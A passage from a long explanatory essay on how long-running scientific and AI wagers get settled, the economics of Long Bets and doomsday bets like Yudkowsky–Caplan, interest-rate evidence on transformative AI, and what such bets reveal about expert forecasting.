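Bettors can agree on who won, or leave the decision to a referee, a committee that runs a test, or the organisation that hosts the bet. In past scientific wagers, losers have rejected a ruling or refused to pay, bettors have forgotten their terms, and experiments have started years late. With a fifty-year bet, the people and institutions who were supposed to settle it may also be gone.

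| Who decides | What it costs | Where it can stall |
|---|---|---|
| The bettors, by agreement | Nothing | One of them won't concede, has died or has forgotten the bet |
| A named referee | Sometimes a fee | The referee dies or has a stake in the result, or the loser rejects the ruling |
| A committee that runs a test | Pay for judges and other participants, and months of planning | Nobody raises the money, or nobody enters a computer |
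| The host of the bet | On Long Bets, half the growth of the stakes | The host closes, or nobody knows the facts it needs |

### Agreement between the bettors

Bettors can settle a wager by agreement even when they have kept poor records. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find the basis of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Koch proposed the bet in a bar in Bremen after a few drinks, according to The Debrief's *25-Year Academic Wager Settled as the Mystery of Consciousness Remains Elusive*.

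The bet was then forgotten until the journalist Per Snaprud came across a recorded interview in which Chalmers mentioned it, according to ZME Science's *Philosopher outsmarts brain scientist in decades long consciousness bet*. Snaprud asked Chalmers about it in 2017 and told the story in *The Consciousness Wager* (2018).

Published accounts of Koch's bet on consciousness give different terms. According to Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled*, Koch needed a "clear" neural pattern underlying consciousness, while The Debrief quotes New Scientist as calling it a "specific signature". Koch could have argued that researchers had found something specific, even if it wasn't clear, but he conceded. He handed over the wine in New York on 23 June 2023, the day before the conversation in Forskning & Framsteg's *The Bet on Consciousness*.

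A bet is harder to settle by agreement when one side has two people. In February 1997 the physicists Stephen Hawking and Kip Thorne bet their colleague John Preskill that a black hole destroys the information that falls into it. The loser would owe the winner an encyclopedia. The bet had no deadline or judge, and nobody can watch a black hole evaporate to find out who is right.

Hawking conceded in Dublin in July 2004 because of a new argument he had worked out himself. Preskill accepted the encyclopedia, although he admitted in *On Hawking's Concession* (2004) that he didn't understand the argument well enough to summarise it and wasn't sure he agreed with it. Thorne wanted to study Hawking's paper first. Hawking joked that if Thorne conceded, "he can pay me back later", according to The New York Times' *About Those Fearsome Black Holes?* (2004). Thorne does not appear to have formally conceded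 since.

The concession showed that Hawking had changed his mind, but it didn't settle the physics. Two weeks later, in *The Truth Is Still Out There* (2004), the physicist Paul Ginsparg called the scientific issues "much less settled" than the wager. If a computer persuades Ben that it is intelligent, his concession will likewise end the bet but may not persuade anyone else.

Bettors who trust each other can also repair a badly worded bet. In 1991 Hawking bet Preskill and Thorne that naked singularities, regions of extreme gravity with no black hole around them, are impossible. Preskill recalls in *Black Hole Bets* that Hawking conceded "on a technicality" in 1997, because naked singularities can form under very special conditions. The same day, the three made a new bet that covered only ordinary conditions. A referee would normally have to rule on the original wording, even if the result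 was unsatisfying.

### A named referee

In 1870 the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace bet John Hampden, who believed the Earth was flat, £500 that he could prove it was curved. Wallace set two markers at equal heights above the water of a straight canal in Norfolk, about 5 km apart, and looked at them through a telescope. The nearer marker appeared higher, as it should if the water curves away from the viewer.

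An independent referee ruled for Wallace, but Hampden never accepted the result and sent Wallace increasingly unpleasant threats. He also sued the man holding the stakes and recovered his own £500, because English law treated wagers as void. Hampden had agreed to the test beforehand, so better criteria would probably not have helped. On Long Bets, the stakes are legally donations, which should make it harder for a loser to recover the money by suing.

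A referee's job is easier if the bettors name their source of data. The climate scientist James Annan bet the astrophysicist David Whitehouse £100 that the Met Office's temperature record would show a new hottest year by the end of 2011. The BBC programme *More or Less* refereed and declared Annan the loser. In that record, 1998 was 0.55°C above the baseline and the closest challenger, 2010, was 0.48°C above it. A reader commenting on *Don't climate bet against the house* (Gavin, 2021) pointed out that Annan would have won with a different temperature record, but he had accepted the Met Office's.

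Bettors can appoint more than one referee to reduce the risk of bias, but then they need a rule for split decisions. In *High Stakes Bet on CoViD's Origins*, a blogger describes a bet in which two judges would hear a debate about whether the virus came from a laboratory, and each could choose "lab", "natural" or "undecided". As the blogger understood it, the side arguing for a natural origin would win with two votes for "natural", or with one if the other judge was undecided. If the same rule applied to the other side, there would be no winner if the judges voted for opposite sides or were both undecided.

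### A committee, a test and a late experiment

Kapor and Kurzweil left their Turing test to a committee. In three trials under their rules, the judges and human foils would spend a combined 126 hours in interviews. Paying them $50 an hour would cost $6,300, almost a third of the $20,000 wager, not including the committee's time or the computer.

There is no record yet of how such a committee performs, but physicists have had to wait for an expensive experiment to settle a bet. In Copenhagen in 2000, a group of them bet on supersymmetry, a theory that predicts partners for the known particles. They gave the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator then under construction near Geneva, ten years to find one. Because of construction delays and a breakdown, the collider had hardly started when the time ran out.

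The sceptics in a bet on supersymmetry could have claimed their prize. "Graciously, we offered to make a new wager," the physicist Poul Damgaard told Symmetry in *The supersymmetric bet*. In 2011 they gave the other side five more years and let everyone change sides, though few did, according to the Niels Bohr International Academy's *Supersymmetry bet settled at NBIA workshop* (2016). Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate, and Garrett Lisi extended a separate $1,000 bet on supersymmetry by one year. Wilczek conceded in August 2016, according to Physics Today's *Frank Wilczek pays up on bet over finding superparticles at the LHC* (2016).

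The Copenhagen group settled that month too. The collider had found no supersymmetric particles, so the 20 physicists who had signed "yes" each owed a bottle of cognac worth at least $100, to be shared among 24 winners. The adjudicator, Nima Arkani-Hamed, had signed "yes", according to Quanta Magazine's *Supersymmetry Bet Settled With Cognac* (2016). He ruled against his own side and handed Damgaard a bottle. His stake did no harm because the result was obvious, but in a close case the other side might have objected.

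The first extension was fair because the bet was about what the collider would find, and the collider had barely run. A second extension would have been almost as easy to justify. According to Symmetry's *Winners declared in SUSY bet*, Arkani-Hamed pointed out that the collider had gathered only 1% of its planned data and compared the bet to begging his teachers for another week to finish his homework. Bettors willing to wait for a late test therefore need to agree how long they will wait.

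### A decision by the host

If two bettors on Long Bets disagree about who won, the Long Now Foundation has to pick one winner, because its rules allow no partial wins. This is difficult when nobody knows the facts. In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him, with a total of $400 at stake.

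COVID-19 then caused far more than a million casualties, so the bet depended on whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident. The bet was still unsettled when UnHerd wrote about it after the deadline. In June 2021 the New Statesman, introducing Rees's article *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), asked whether it was time to decide a winner.

In Nature's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the 27 original members of a World Health Organization advisory group wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, but they still did not regard the question as closed. The obvious solution is that Rees, who made the claim, loses unless somebody proves an accident. Ridley expected Rees to lose but thought this would probably be the wrong result. The two bettors could have avoided the problem by agreeing in 2017 on how strong the evidence had to be and what would happen if it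 fell short.

### A loser who won't pay

In 2005 Annan made a $10,000 bet with two Russian solar physicists, Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, who expected a weaker sun to cool the planet. They bet that 2012–2017 would be cooler than 1998–2003. The measure was clear, the data were public, and the result was not close. The earlier period averaged about 0.54°C above the twentieth-century mean. The first five years of the later one averaged 0.78°C above it, according to DeSmog's *A 12-Year-Old Bet on Global Warming Is About to Pay Out* (2017).

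The physicists did not pay. As Waldman reported in *Scientists bet $10K on the climate. Guess who lost* (2018), Bashkirtsev instead proposed a new bet for $100,000 over another eight years. Annan declined because he doubted he would ever be paid. He wrote that "settlement risk was the biggest uncertainty right from the start", and that he had hoped the two physicists would value their reputations more than the stake.

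Gavin reported in February 2021 that they had still not paid and had not answered Annan's emails in two years. Smaller debts can also be hard to collect. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather said that the weather forecaster Joe Bastardi owed him four or five steak dinners.

The simplest remedy is escrow, in which a third party holds both stakes from the start. One of Gavin's readers bet $1,000 in December 2020 on who would become president the next month. A neutral third party held both sides' cheques, and the winner had no trouble collecting. For a fifty-year bet, the third party would have to invest the money and still exist when the bet ended.

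### What fifty years adds

If Ana and Ben each have an independent 50% chance of being alive in fifty years, there is only a 25% chance that both will be alive to agree on the result. A death can also end a bet if nobody has planned for it. Another of Gavin's readers bet a Swedish blogger on the rate of global warming, with the bet divided into four five-year periods with rising stakes. Each man won one period, and then the blogger died. The reader regarded the last two periods as cancelled, although they had the highest stakes and would have been the best test of the trend.

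Bettors on Long Bets pay their stakes in advance, so a bet continues if one of them dies, and the Long Now Foundation decides who won. If the winner is dead and the chosen charity has disappeared or changed radically, the foundation may pick another charity close to the winner's original intention.

The host may not last either. An organisation with a 1% chance of closing in any year has about a 40% chance of closing within fifty years. Long Bets' published rules don't cover the foundation's closure. Bettors also sign a separate agreement, which the foundation describes as protecting its longevity, but anyone making a fifty-year bet should get a written answer about where the money and records would go if it closed.

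The rules have no general provision for a test that nobody holds, so the result can depend on how each claim is worded. Kapor claims that no computer will have passed by 2029, so he wins if nobody holds the test. If a predictor instead claimed that every computer entered in a test would fail, and nobody entered one, the foundation would have to decide whether the claim was true.

The words and data sources that a bet relies on can also change. A "computer" was once a person who did calculations for a living, and "intelligent" already has several meanings. Annan and the Russians agreed to use data from the US National Climatic Data Center, which had a new name by the time the bet ended. That caused no trouble, but the Met Office discontinued the record used in Annan's bet with Whitehouse less than three years after the deadline. In a longer bet, the source might disappear before the result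 is known.

Long Bets partly deals with changes in the meaning of words by approving the wording in advance and publishing both sides' arguments. An adjudicator in 2076 could read the arguments to learn what the bettors meant. But no rule requires the foundation to prefer a word's original meaning to its meaning in 2076, so the bettors should say which they want.

### Draft clauses for a fifty-year bet

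Suppose Ana and Ben make a second bet, on whether a computer will pass a test of human-level intelligence by the end of 2076. They attach the test's rules, including the number of judges, the pass mark and the number of tries. The rest of the agreement could read like this:

1. **Cut-off date.** Ana wins if a computer passes the attached test by 31 December 2076. A test completed by then counts if its organisers publish the result by 30 June 2077. Ana and Ben may extend these dates once, by up to five years, if both sign before the cut-off.
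2. **Evidence.** The adjudicator may consider only tests that followed the attached rules and whose organisers published full transcripts. Words keep their 2026 meanings, as the attached definitions and the bettors' essays explain them. If an institution named in the rules merges or changes its name, its successor replaces it.
3. **Adjudicator and successor.** If Ana and Ben agree in writing on who won, that ends the bet. Otherwise Carla decides by 31 December 2077. She and every later adjudicator must have no stake in the result and must name a successor within a year of taking the post. If the post is vacant, the head of a named university fills it within 90 days. Ana and Ben each choose a representative, who may call for a test after their death but may not concede or extend the bet.
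4. **Default result.** Either side may call for one test in 2075 or 2076, and the fund will pay for it with up to half its value. If no computer has passed by the cut-off, Ben wins, even if nobody held a test. A side that blocks a test the other has properly called loses. If no adjudicator rules in time, the two charities share the money equally.
5. **Payment.** Ana and Ben each donate $1,000 to a named foundation on signing. It invests the money, reports to both sides every year and pays the winner's charity within 60 days of the ruling. If it closes, it must transfer the money and all records to a second named foundation. If the winner's charity has closed, the adjudicator chooses the one closest to it in purpose.

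A bettor who blocks a test needs to forfeit the whole stake. If the money were split equally instead, a bettor who expected to lose could save half of it by blocking the test. An equal split is reasonable when the adjudicator fails to rule, because that may not be either bettor's fault.

Suppose Carla dies in 2049 and Ana in 2060, and nobody has held a test by 2075. Carla's successor takes over, and Ana's representative calls for a test. If the fund has grown 4% a year faster than inflation, with no fees, the original $2,000 is worth about $14,200 in today's money. Half of that, $7,100, would just cover the 126 hours of interviews in three trials like Kapor and Kurzweil's. The representative would still have to find somebody to supply a computer.

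If nobody does, Ben's side wins, even if computers have been doing most people's jobs for decades. Ana could ask for a clause that lets the adjudicator rule on what a computer could have done, as the judges of Marcus and Brundage's bet may. She would be less likely to lose on a technicality, but the result would depend on the judgement of somebody who may not have been born yet.

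## What do the stakes and odds say about what the bettors believe?

The odds of a bet set the lowest chance of winning at which a bettor can expect to break even. They are a good guide to what people believe only when people bet for the money, and most people who make long-term wagers on AI probably don't. If the Long Now Foundation takes half of each year's growth, Kapor and Kurzweil would each have needed to be about 96% sure of winning to expect a profit. Nobody could be sure enough to justify a fifty-year bet on those terms. Bets on whether AI will end the world are even harder to interpret, because those who bet that it will can never collect.

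### The break-even probability

Suppose Ana stakes an amount *a* to win an amount *b* from Ben, and her chance of winning is *p*. Her average gain is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*a*, which is positive when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*), her break-even probability. If each stakes $1,000, both have a break-even probability of 50%. If Ben stakes $3,000 against her $1,000, hers falls to 25% and his rises to 75%.

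In the bet on explosive growth, MacAskill's side risks $60,000 and Moll's side $240,000. If all five are betting for money, MacAskill's side thinks growth of 15% in a year is more than 20% likely, and Moll's side thinks it is less likely than that. The bet would look the same whether MacAskill put the chance at 25% or at 90%.

Bettors who give long odds show more about what they believe. The physicist Richard Feynman gave 50-to-1 odds that subatomic reactions treat left and right alike, as Kelly recounted in Wired in 2002. To give those odds for money, he had to be 98% sure. He lost the bet when experiments in 1957 proved him wrong.

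Brundage would normally need to be 91% sure of winning to risk $20,000 for Marcus's $2,000. Because his $20,000 goes to charity whoever wins, he can accept those odds with far less confidence if he thinks Marcus's choice of charity will be nearly as good as his own.

### What waiting costs

Ana could have invested her stake elsewhere while the bet ran, and the return she gives up is her opportunity cost. Suppose the stakes grow at a rate *g* in the fund and her money would earn *r* elsewhere. After *T* years the winner's share is (*a* + *b*)(1 + *g*)^*T*, while Ana's own stake would have become *a*(1 + *r*)^*T*. For the bet to pay, *p* times the first amount must exceed the second, so her threshold becomes:

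*p* = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] × [(1 + *r*)/(1 + *g*)]^*T*

An undated copy of the Long Now Foundation's rules gives the foundation half of the growth, as in 2002. If investments earn 5% a year and the foundation takes half of each year's growth, *r* is 5% and *g* is 2.5%. At equal stakes, the threshold starts at 50% and rises by about 2.4% of its value each year, reaching 96% after the 27 years of Kapor and Kurzweil's bet.

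Over 27 years, $10,000 invested at 5% becomes about $37,300, while the combined stakes of $20,000, growing at 2.5%, become about $39,000. So even a bettor certain to win would gain only about $1,600 more for his charity than by investing his $10,000 himself. Over fifty years, the winner's charity would get about $68,700 from the bet, much less than the $114,700 his own investment would produce.

The rules don't specify when the foundation takes its half. In *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019), jefftk assumes it waits until the bet ends, which is much more favorable to long bets because the whole fund keeps compounding. The table applies both assumptions to equal stakes and a 5% return.

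| Length of bet | Threshold if the foundation takes half each year | Threshold if it takes half at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 52% | 52% |
| 10 years | 64% | 62% |
| 27 years | 96% | 79% |
| 50 years | 167%, so impossible | 92% |

The first assumption seems more natural, because the foundation has running costs every year and its rules describe the money as "drawn off". But if the second is right, a fifty-year bet could still pay off for a very confident person.

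The bet is a worse deal if the money could earn more elsewhere. jefftk found that if investments earn 7%, a bettor who is 75% sure of winning breaks even at 16 years, and one who is 90% sure breaks even at 32. He was surprised that an organisation devoted to long-term thinking would penalise long bets so heavily. Gwern also assumed 7% for other investments and guessed that the fund earns 3%. He calculated that a ten-year bettor has to be 73% sure and that no bet longer than about 18 years can pay.

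If Kurzweil and Kapor were both betting for money and the foundation takes its half each year, Kurzweil had to be at least 96% sure that a computer would pass the Turing test, and Kapor at least 96% sure that none would. Even the 85% on Barnett's Metaculus question, a generous estimate of Kurzweil's chances with four years to go, would have been too low.

### Why people bet anyway

Suppose Kurzweil thought in 2002 that he had a 60% chance of winning. On average, his charity would get about $23,400 from the bet in 2029, which is $13,900 less than if he had invested his stake for it. At 5% a year, that shortfall was worth about $3,700 in 2002. If he thought his chance was only 50%, it was worth about $4,800. Either is a small price for 27 years of attention to his ideas, so the stake doesn't show whether he was 60% or 95% sure.

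Long Bets' original programmer, who was not speaking for the foundation, defended it in much the same way in a comment on jefftk's post. He accepted the arithmetic but said people rarely make a Long Bet to maximise a donation. Buffett could have given his charity the money without noticing. According to the programmer, Buffett wanted "a clear, visible test of contrasting views", and the bet was in the news on and off for more than ten years.

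Reputation matters even without publicity. Pierre Hohenberg, a physicist who added a bet or two to the lost book at Bell Labs, told Wired that the stakes were mainly symbolic and that people were competing for prestige among their peers. Kelly thinks a public bet also commits people to a view, because it filters out the half-hearted and makes it harder for losers to forget. A bet does this less well when the stake is tiny compared with the bettor's income.

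The calculation can also depend on how much bettors value the recipients. The programmer suspected that many see the foundation's share of the growth as another donation to a cause they like. If they value it as highly as their chosen charity, their threshold falls below 50%, because the foundation gets its share whoever wins. Other readers pointed out that the loser's money also goes to charity. A bettor who is wrong therefore loses little if he admires the other side's charity, and loses his whole stake only if he thinks that charity is useless.

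The foundation also provides a service for very long bets that is hard to find elsewhere. One bet on the site runs from 2002 to 2150. The programmer doubted that any charitable fund would look after $1,000 for 150 years and then choose a suitable recipient, and none would keep a public record and judge the result.

### The case for closing Long Bets

In 2017 Gwern argued that the foundation should wind Long Bets down. He counted about 1.9 bets a year since its launch, and fewer than one a year after 2005. Buffett's bet made up nearly all of the money at stake, and the other bets totaled $41,800. Gwern estimated that without Buffett's bet the fund would earn less than $2,000 a year, and that the foundation's half would not pay a part-time employee for two weeks.

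He also thought the site did little to hold anybody to account. Its predictors should believe their claims are at least 50% likely, since they offer to bet at even odds. But among the predictions whose dates had passed, he found more than three times as many false as true. Predictors don't have to pay their stake until they accept a challenger, so a careless prediction costs them only the $50 fee.

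Gwern proposed that the foundation pay out the bets with an obvious winner, send the other stakes straight to the charities, and keep the site as an archive. If the foundation preferred to save Long Bets, he wanted it to allow unequal odds, collect stakes in advance, invest the stakes in a global stock index, reject crank predictions, and encourage its own wealthy supporters to bet.

The foundation told Gwern by email that it intended to publish a review of the fund's performance at the end of 2017. It also said it would keep his list of bad predictions in mind if it ever updated the site. No public answer to his case for closure has been found, but the Long Now Foundation still lists Long Bets among its major projects, as "a public arena for accountable predictions".

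The programmer's defence came two years later, and Gwern answered it in the same discussion. Gwern argued that the even-odds rule undermined all of the site's goals, and that PredictIt, a political prediction market, did more in about a week than Long Bets had done in almost two decades. Another commenter thought the comparison unfair because Long Bets had never been a priority for the foundation. Gwern replied that Long Bets had a high-profile launch with famous supporters, and was not a priority now because it had failed.

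Gwern is right that few people use the site, and publicity explains Buffett's bet better than it explains the lack of others. The foundation could adopt most of Gwern's reforms without giving up anything the programmer values. Closing the site would have been worse. Kapor and Kurzweil's bet had no obvious winner in 2017, so under Gwern's plan their money would have gone to charity and nobody would have ruled on the result.

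The rules dismiss unequal odds: "Odds-making is for gamblers, not the game here". One of jefftk's readers suggested getting round this by adding a lottery to the claim. Suppose Ana thinks an event is 40% likely and Ben thinks it is 5% likely. Neither would bet on it happening at even odds. They could instead bet on the claim that either the event will happen or the last two digits of the Dow Jones share index on a set day will be between 00 and 44, which has a 45% chance. Ana should then think the combined claim is 67% likely and Ben 48%, so an even bet suits them both. The foundation would still have to approve a claim that is partly a lottery.

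### Bets on the end of the world

If Ana bets Ben $100 that AI will kill everyone by 2030, she can lose the money but never win any. Yudkowsky and Caplan avoided this problem in their January 2017 bet by having Caplan pay Yudkowsky, the pessimist, $100 up front. Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030.

The payments match those of a loan. Money that doubles in thirteen years grows at about 5.5% a year, and because Yudkowsky must adjust for inflation, this is a real interest rate. Caplan described the wager as mainly a bet that real rates would stay below 5.5%, since otherwise he could have doubled his money without Yudkowsky. He thought such high rates were very unlikely but "vastly more likely" than doomsday.

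If both men discount future money at 2% a year after inflation, $200 in 2030 was worth about $155 in 2017. Yudkowsky has to pay only if the world survives, so if the chance of catastrophe is *q*, the debt costs him (1 − *q*) × $155 on average. When *q* is about 35%, this equals the $100 he received. Yudkowsky gains on average if the chance is higher, and Caplan gains if it is lower.

The break-even chance falls from 50% at a discount rate of zero to 17% at a rate of 4%. Someone who would otherwise borrow on a credit card at 10% above inflation should take Caplan's $100 even if he is certain the world will survive.

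Caplan also has to consider whether Yudkowsky will pay. If there is a 10% chance that he won't, even if the world survives, Caplan gains only if the chance of catastrophe is below about 28%. One of Caplan's readers, Ted Sanders, thought the biggest question was whether both sides would remember the bet and bother to settle it. Another, Sam, suspected that Yudkowsky's reliability as a borrower was connected to his belief in the danger. The economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. He answered that the bet put two prominent intellectuals on record.

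The bet also covers only a very specific catastrophe. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth, so Yudkowsky would owe $200 even after a disaster that killed 99% of people. Caplan also wins if somebody who controls an AI deliberately uses it to end the world. A person could therefore expect a terrible outcome from AI and still think Yudkowsky's side was a bad bet.

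Yudkowsky said the wager did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance", although people might infer something from his choosing 2030. He explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump, while Caplan kept winning. He had joked about exploiting this by getting Caplan to bet on the survival of the world. We therefore can't conclude from the bet that Yudkowsky put the chance of catastrophe above 35%.

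Yudkowsky also received his money first in his 2008 bet with Unknown, who paid $10 for a possible return of $1,000. Ignoring interest, Unknown needed only a 1% chance of collecting to break even. In a comment on Caplan's post, Unknown wrote that the world would certainly survive an unfriendly superintelligence, and that the main uncertainty was whether anybody would build one.

Good outcomes can reduce the value of money as well. If MacAskill's side wins the bet on explosive growth, Americans will be getting much richer, and an extra dollar will probably matter less to the winners. If it were worth half as much to them as in an ordinary year, the break-even chance of explosive growth would rise from 20% to 33%. It would rise for Moll's side too, because they would be paying in dollars they valued less. So the odds can understate how likely MacAskill's side thinks such growth is.

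### Can interest rates reveal what investors expect?

Anyone who expects the world to end soon has a reason to borrow, as Yudkowsky did, and anyone who expects to be rich soon has a reason to spend now instead of saving. If many investors expected either, fewer would lend and interest rates would rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use this reasoning to ask whether markets expect transformative AI, which would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They developed the argument further in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

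They start from a standard formula in economics, the Ramsey rule:

*r* = ρ + σ*g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth rate of the economy. The term ρ measures how much people discount the future, partly because they might die first, and σ measures how much they want to keep their spending steady over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year implies a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies a rate of 31%.

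Investors are uncertain whether or when AI will cause such growth, so Chow and colleagues built a model in which the yearly chance of transformative AI starts at 2% and rises to 4% by the late 2030s. They assumed that, if it arrives, it has a 15% chance of killing everyone and an 85% chance of raising growth to 30%. The model gives a thirty-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without transformative AI. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%.

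Very early arrival would raise interest rates much more. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027 would add 13 percentage points to the thirty-year rate, and a 50% chance by 2032 would add 6.5. Chow and colleagues conclude that either investors did not expect transformative AI soon or the market was badly wrong. If the market was wrong, people who recognized the error could bet against government bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise.

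That bet has the same flaw as Ana's, because AI might kill everyone before the market corrects itself. Chow and colleagues reply that borrowing still makes sense. If you think there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead next year, an interest-free $10 loan costs you only $5 on average.

Other sceptics about early AGI took up the argument. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) calls a one-year real interest rate of 1.2% in May 2023 "utterly at odds" with AGI in the next twenty years. But a one-year rate mainly reflects what investors expect over the next year. The paper also gives a thirty-year rate of 1.6%, which is better evidence.

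The main objection is that expectations about AI can push interest rates down as well as up. People who are unsure whether AI will make them rich or take their jobs may save more as a precaution. If people expect only a few to benefit, the rest still have reason to save. Chow and colleagues answer that rich investors have the most influence on prices, so their wish to spend now should dominate. They also think growth of 30% would have to benefit nearly everyone.

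Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of economic growth on saving depends on the kind of growth people expect. If growth meant only more of the same goods, people would have less reason to save. But if they expected AI to produce treatments that add decades of healthy life, they might save more now to afford them.

Bond markets have since behaved in a way the simple theory doesn't predict. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied American government bonds around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released new AI models. Long-term yields, the interest rates the bonds pay, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters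 expected general AI sooner.

On the simple theory, this would mean impressive new models made investors expect slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi consider several other explanations. AI may shift wealth away from the people who buy safe bonds, so they expect to be poorer even as the economy grows. It may enrich wealthy households that save much of their income, or make government debt safer by improving the public finances. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right, but they conclude that investors do take transformative AI seriously.

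The type of model seems to matter too. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren's follow-up to an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, compares closed models, which companies keep to themselves, with open models, which anyone can download. They report that in his results yields fell after releases of closed models and rose after releases of open ones.

So a low interest rate doesn't prove that investors dismiss AI. Still, it is hard to believe that most of them expected 30% growth within five years when they were lending for thirty years at 1.6%. A smaller probability of transformative AI is much harder to detect in interest rates. In Chow and colleagues' model, a 10% chance of it by 2043 adds only half a percentage point to the thirty-year rate. That rate rose by about two points in 2022, and Chow and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to inflation, the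 war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

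## What do the wagers show about expert forecasts of AI?

The wagers show that well-informed people have misjudged the timing of AI progress by years, some expecting it too early and others too late. We can learn little from them about how accurate experts are in general, because there have been few bets and the bettors volunteered. Surveys reach far more people. In the latest large survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. In the 2016 survey, the date was 2061. Researchers who made public predictions before 1980 expected human-level AI too soon, while several bettors since 2022 have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. There is no good evidence that betting makes such forecasts more accurate.

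### What one bet can show

Researchers have replayed the bet between Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich many times, and the replays show how much a single result depends on luck. Ehrlich believed that a growing population would make resources scarcer. In 1980 he and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the metals cost more than $1,000 ten years later, adjusted for inflation, Simon would pay the difference. If they cost less, Ehrlich's side would. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

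Many people took Simon's win as proof that scarcity is not a serious problem. In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) calculated who would have won the same bet in every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 60 of the 98 periods, or 61%, and 1980–1990 was among his 15 worst. The 98 results are weaker evidence than they look, because each period shares nine of its ten years with the next. Earlier researchers had looked only at the ten separate decades of the twentieth century, and found that Simon would have won five of them by large margins.

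HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight?*, which is sympathetic to Simon, measures the price of the metals in hours of blue-collar work instead of dollars. By that measure, Simon wins 54% of the periods up to 2019. The original contract cancelled the bet if the United States was at war on the closing date, and leaving out wartime years raises his share to 70%. Both changes help Simon because wages rose faster than prices over the century and the wartime years include the War on Terror, when metal prices boomed. *Better lucky than good*, a 2022 paper that treats the bet as an investment problem, concludes that Ehrlich should win more often than not if he picks his metals carefully.

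The choice of measure mattered even more in a later bet that Simon declined. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered to bet him that 15 trends would get worse over ten years, including carbon dioxide in the air and cropland per person. Simon would have lost on 11 of them. He wanted to bet on human welfare instead. *Truth Serum* reports that on his own measures he would have lost only on skin cancer, and that life expectancy rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 68.7 in 2004. Each side could have won a bet on the measures it preferred. Bettors on AI face a similar choice between exam scores and economic growth.

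A single result is also weak evidence when both sides had a real chance of winning. Suppose you think Ana's and Ben's theories of AI are equally likely to be right, and that Ana has a 60% chance of winning their bet if her theory is right and a 40% chance if Ben's is. A win for Ana should then raise your confidence in her theory only from 50% to 60%. She would have to win eight more such bets than she lost before you could be 95% sure. A win is much stronger evidence if it was very unlikely under the loser's theory. Caplan did not expect AI to get as many A's as B's until 2029, so GPT-4's A in 2023 was strong evidence against the reasoning behind his forecast.

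The calculation assumes that the bets are independent, but the recent AI bets are not. Barnett, Besiroglu and Caplan all misjudged the same few years of progress in language models, and Barnett and Caplan changed their minds because of GPT-4 within weeks of each other. Their three errors are weaker evidence than three errors from different decades would be.

### Who bets, and on what

Few AI researchers bet, even when it is easy. In 2018 *AI Magazine*, a journal of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, launched *The AI Bookie*, a column that helps researchers turn their predictions into bets with clear outcomes. One of its three editors, Kurt Bollacker, worked for the Long Now Foundation.

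By 2021 the column's editors were disappointed. In *Betting on bets*, Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker reported "universal approval" of the idea, but almost nobody responded when they asked for bets. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had supplied ten predictions, and nobody had challenged any of them. The column had published three full bets, on voice interfaces, autonomous weapons and whether AI will stop needing people to label its data, and the editors got all three by "arm twisting". One editor was a party to the first bet. For the bet on labelling, the editors took over a conference workshop for an hour, split the participants into groups and had them argue both sides. One group was interested enough to continue for almost a year.

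Welty and colleagues suspect that researchers fear being publicly wrong, which happens to one side of every bet but rarely to someone who publishes a scientific paper. A bet also takes months to write and does less for a career than a journal article. And researchers learn to test hypotheses, not to look for people who disagree with them. To help them find opponents, the editors proposed five bets of their own. One was that within three years, very large models would prove too expensive for what they achieved. Anyone who bet yes would probably have lost, since AI companies were spending far more on large models by 2024.

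Horvitz's predictions are hard to interpret, like any challenge that nobody accepts. But if his colleagues agreed with them, they reveal a serious gap in the evidence from bets, because nobody bets when nearly all experts hold the same view. A record of wagers will therefore leave out the forecasts that the whole field gets wrong.

Gamblers have been much keener on questions that will be settled soon. Raab (2025) reported that trading on AI prediction markets had reached around $20 million in August 2025, much of it on which company had the best model. Foster McCoy, a 27-year-old day trader, made $10,000 in a few hours by betting against the success of GPT-5's release. He had noticed that other people were misreading a website that ranks models, which takes skill but not much insight into when computers will match people.

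Even among the bets people do make, the early results are misleading, because usually only the side backing AI can win before the deadline. For example, twenty bets might each have a ten-year deadline, with AI reaching half of the milestones at a rate of one a year. After four years, AI's backers would have won all four of the settled bets, although each side would eventually win ten. Some of the bets from the early 2020s are at this stage. Early concessions like Barnett's skew the early results further, while Hanson had to wait until 2025 to claim his win on automation.

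### What experts thought around 2008

Surveys avoid some of these problems because respondents don't have to find an opponent or risk money. But surveys have their own selection problem, as two polls from around the time of the supposed Rothberg–Koller bet show.

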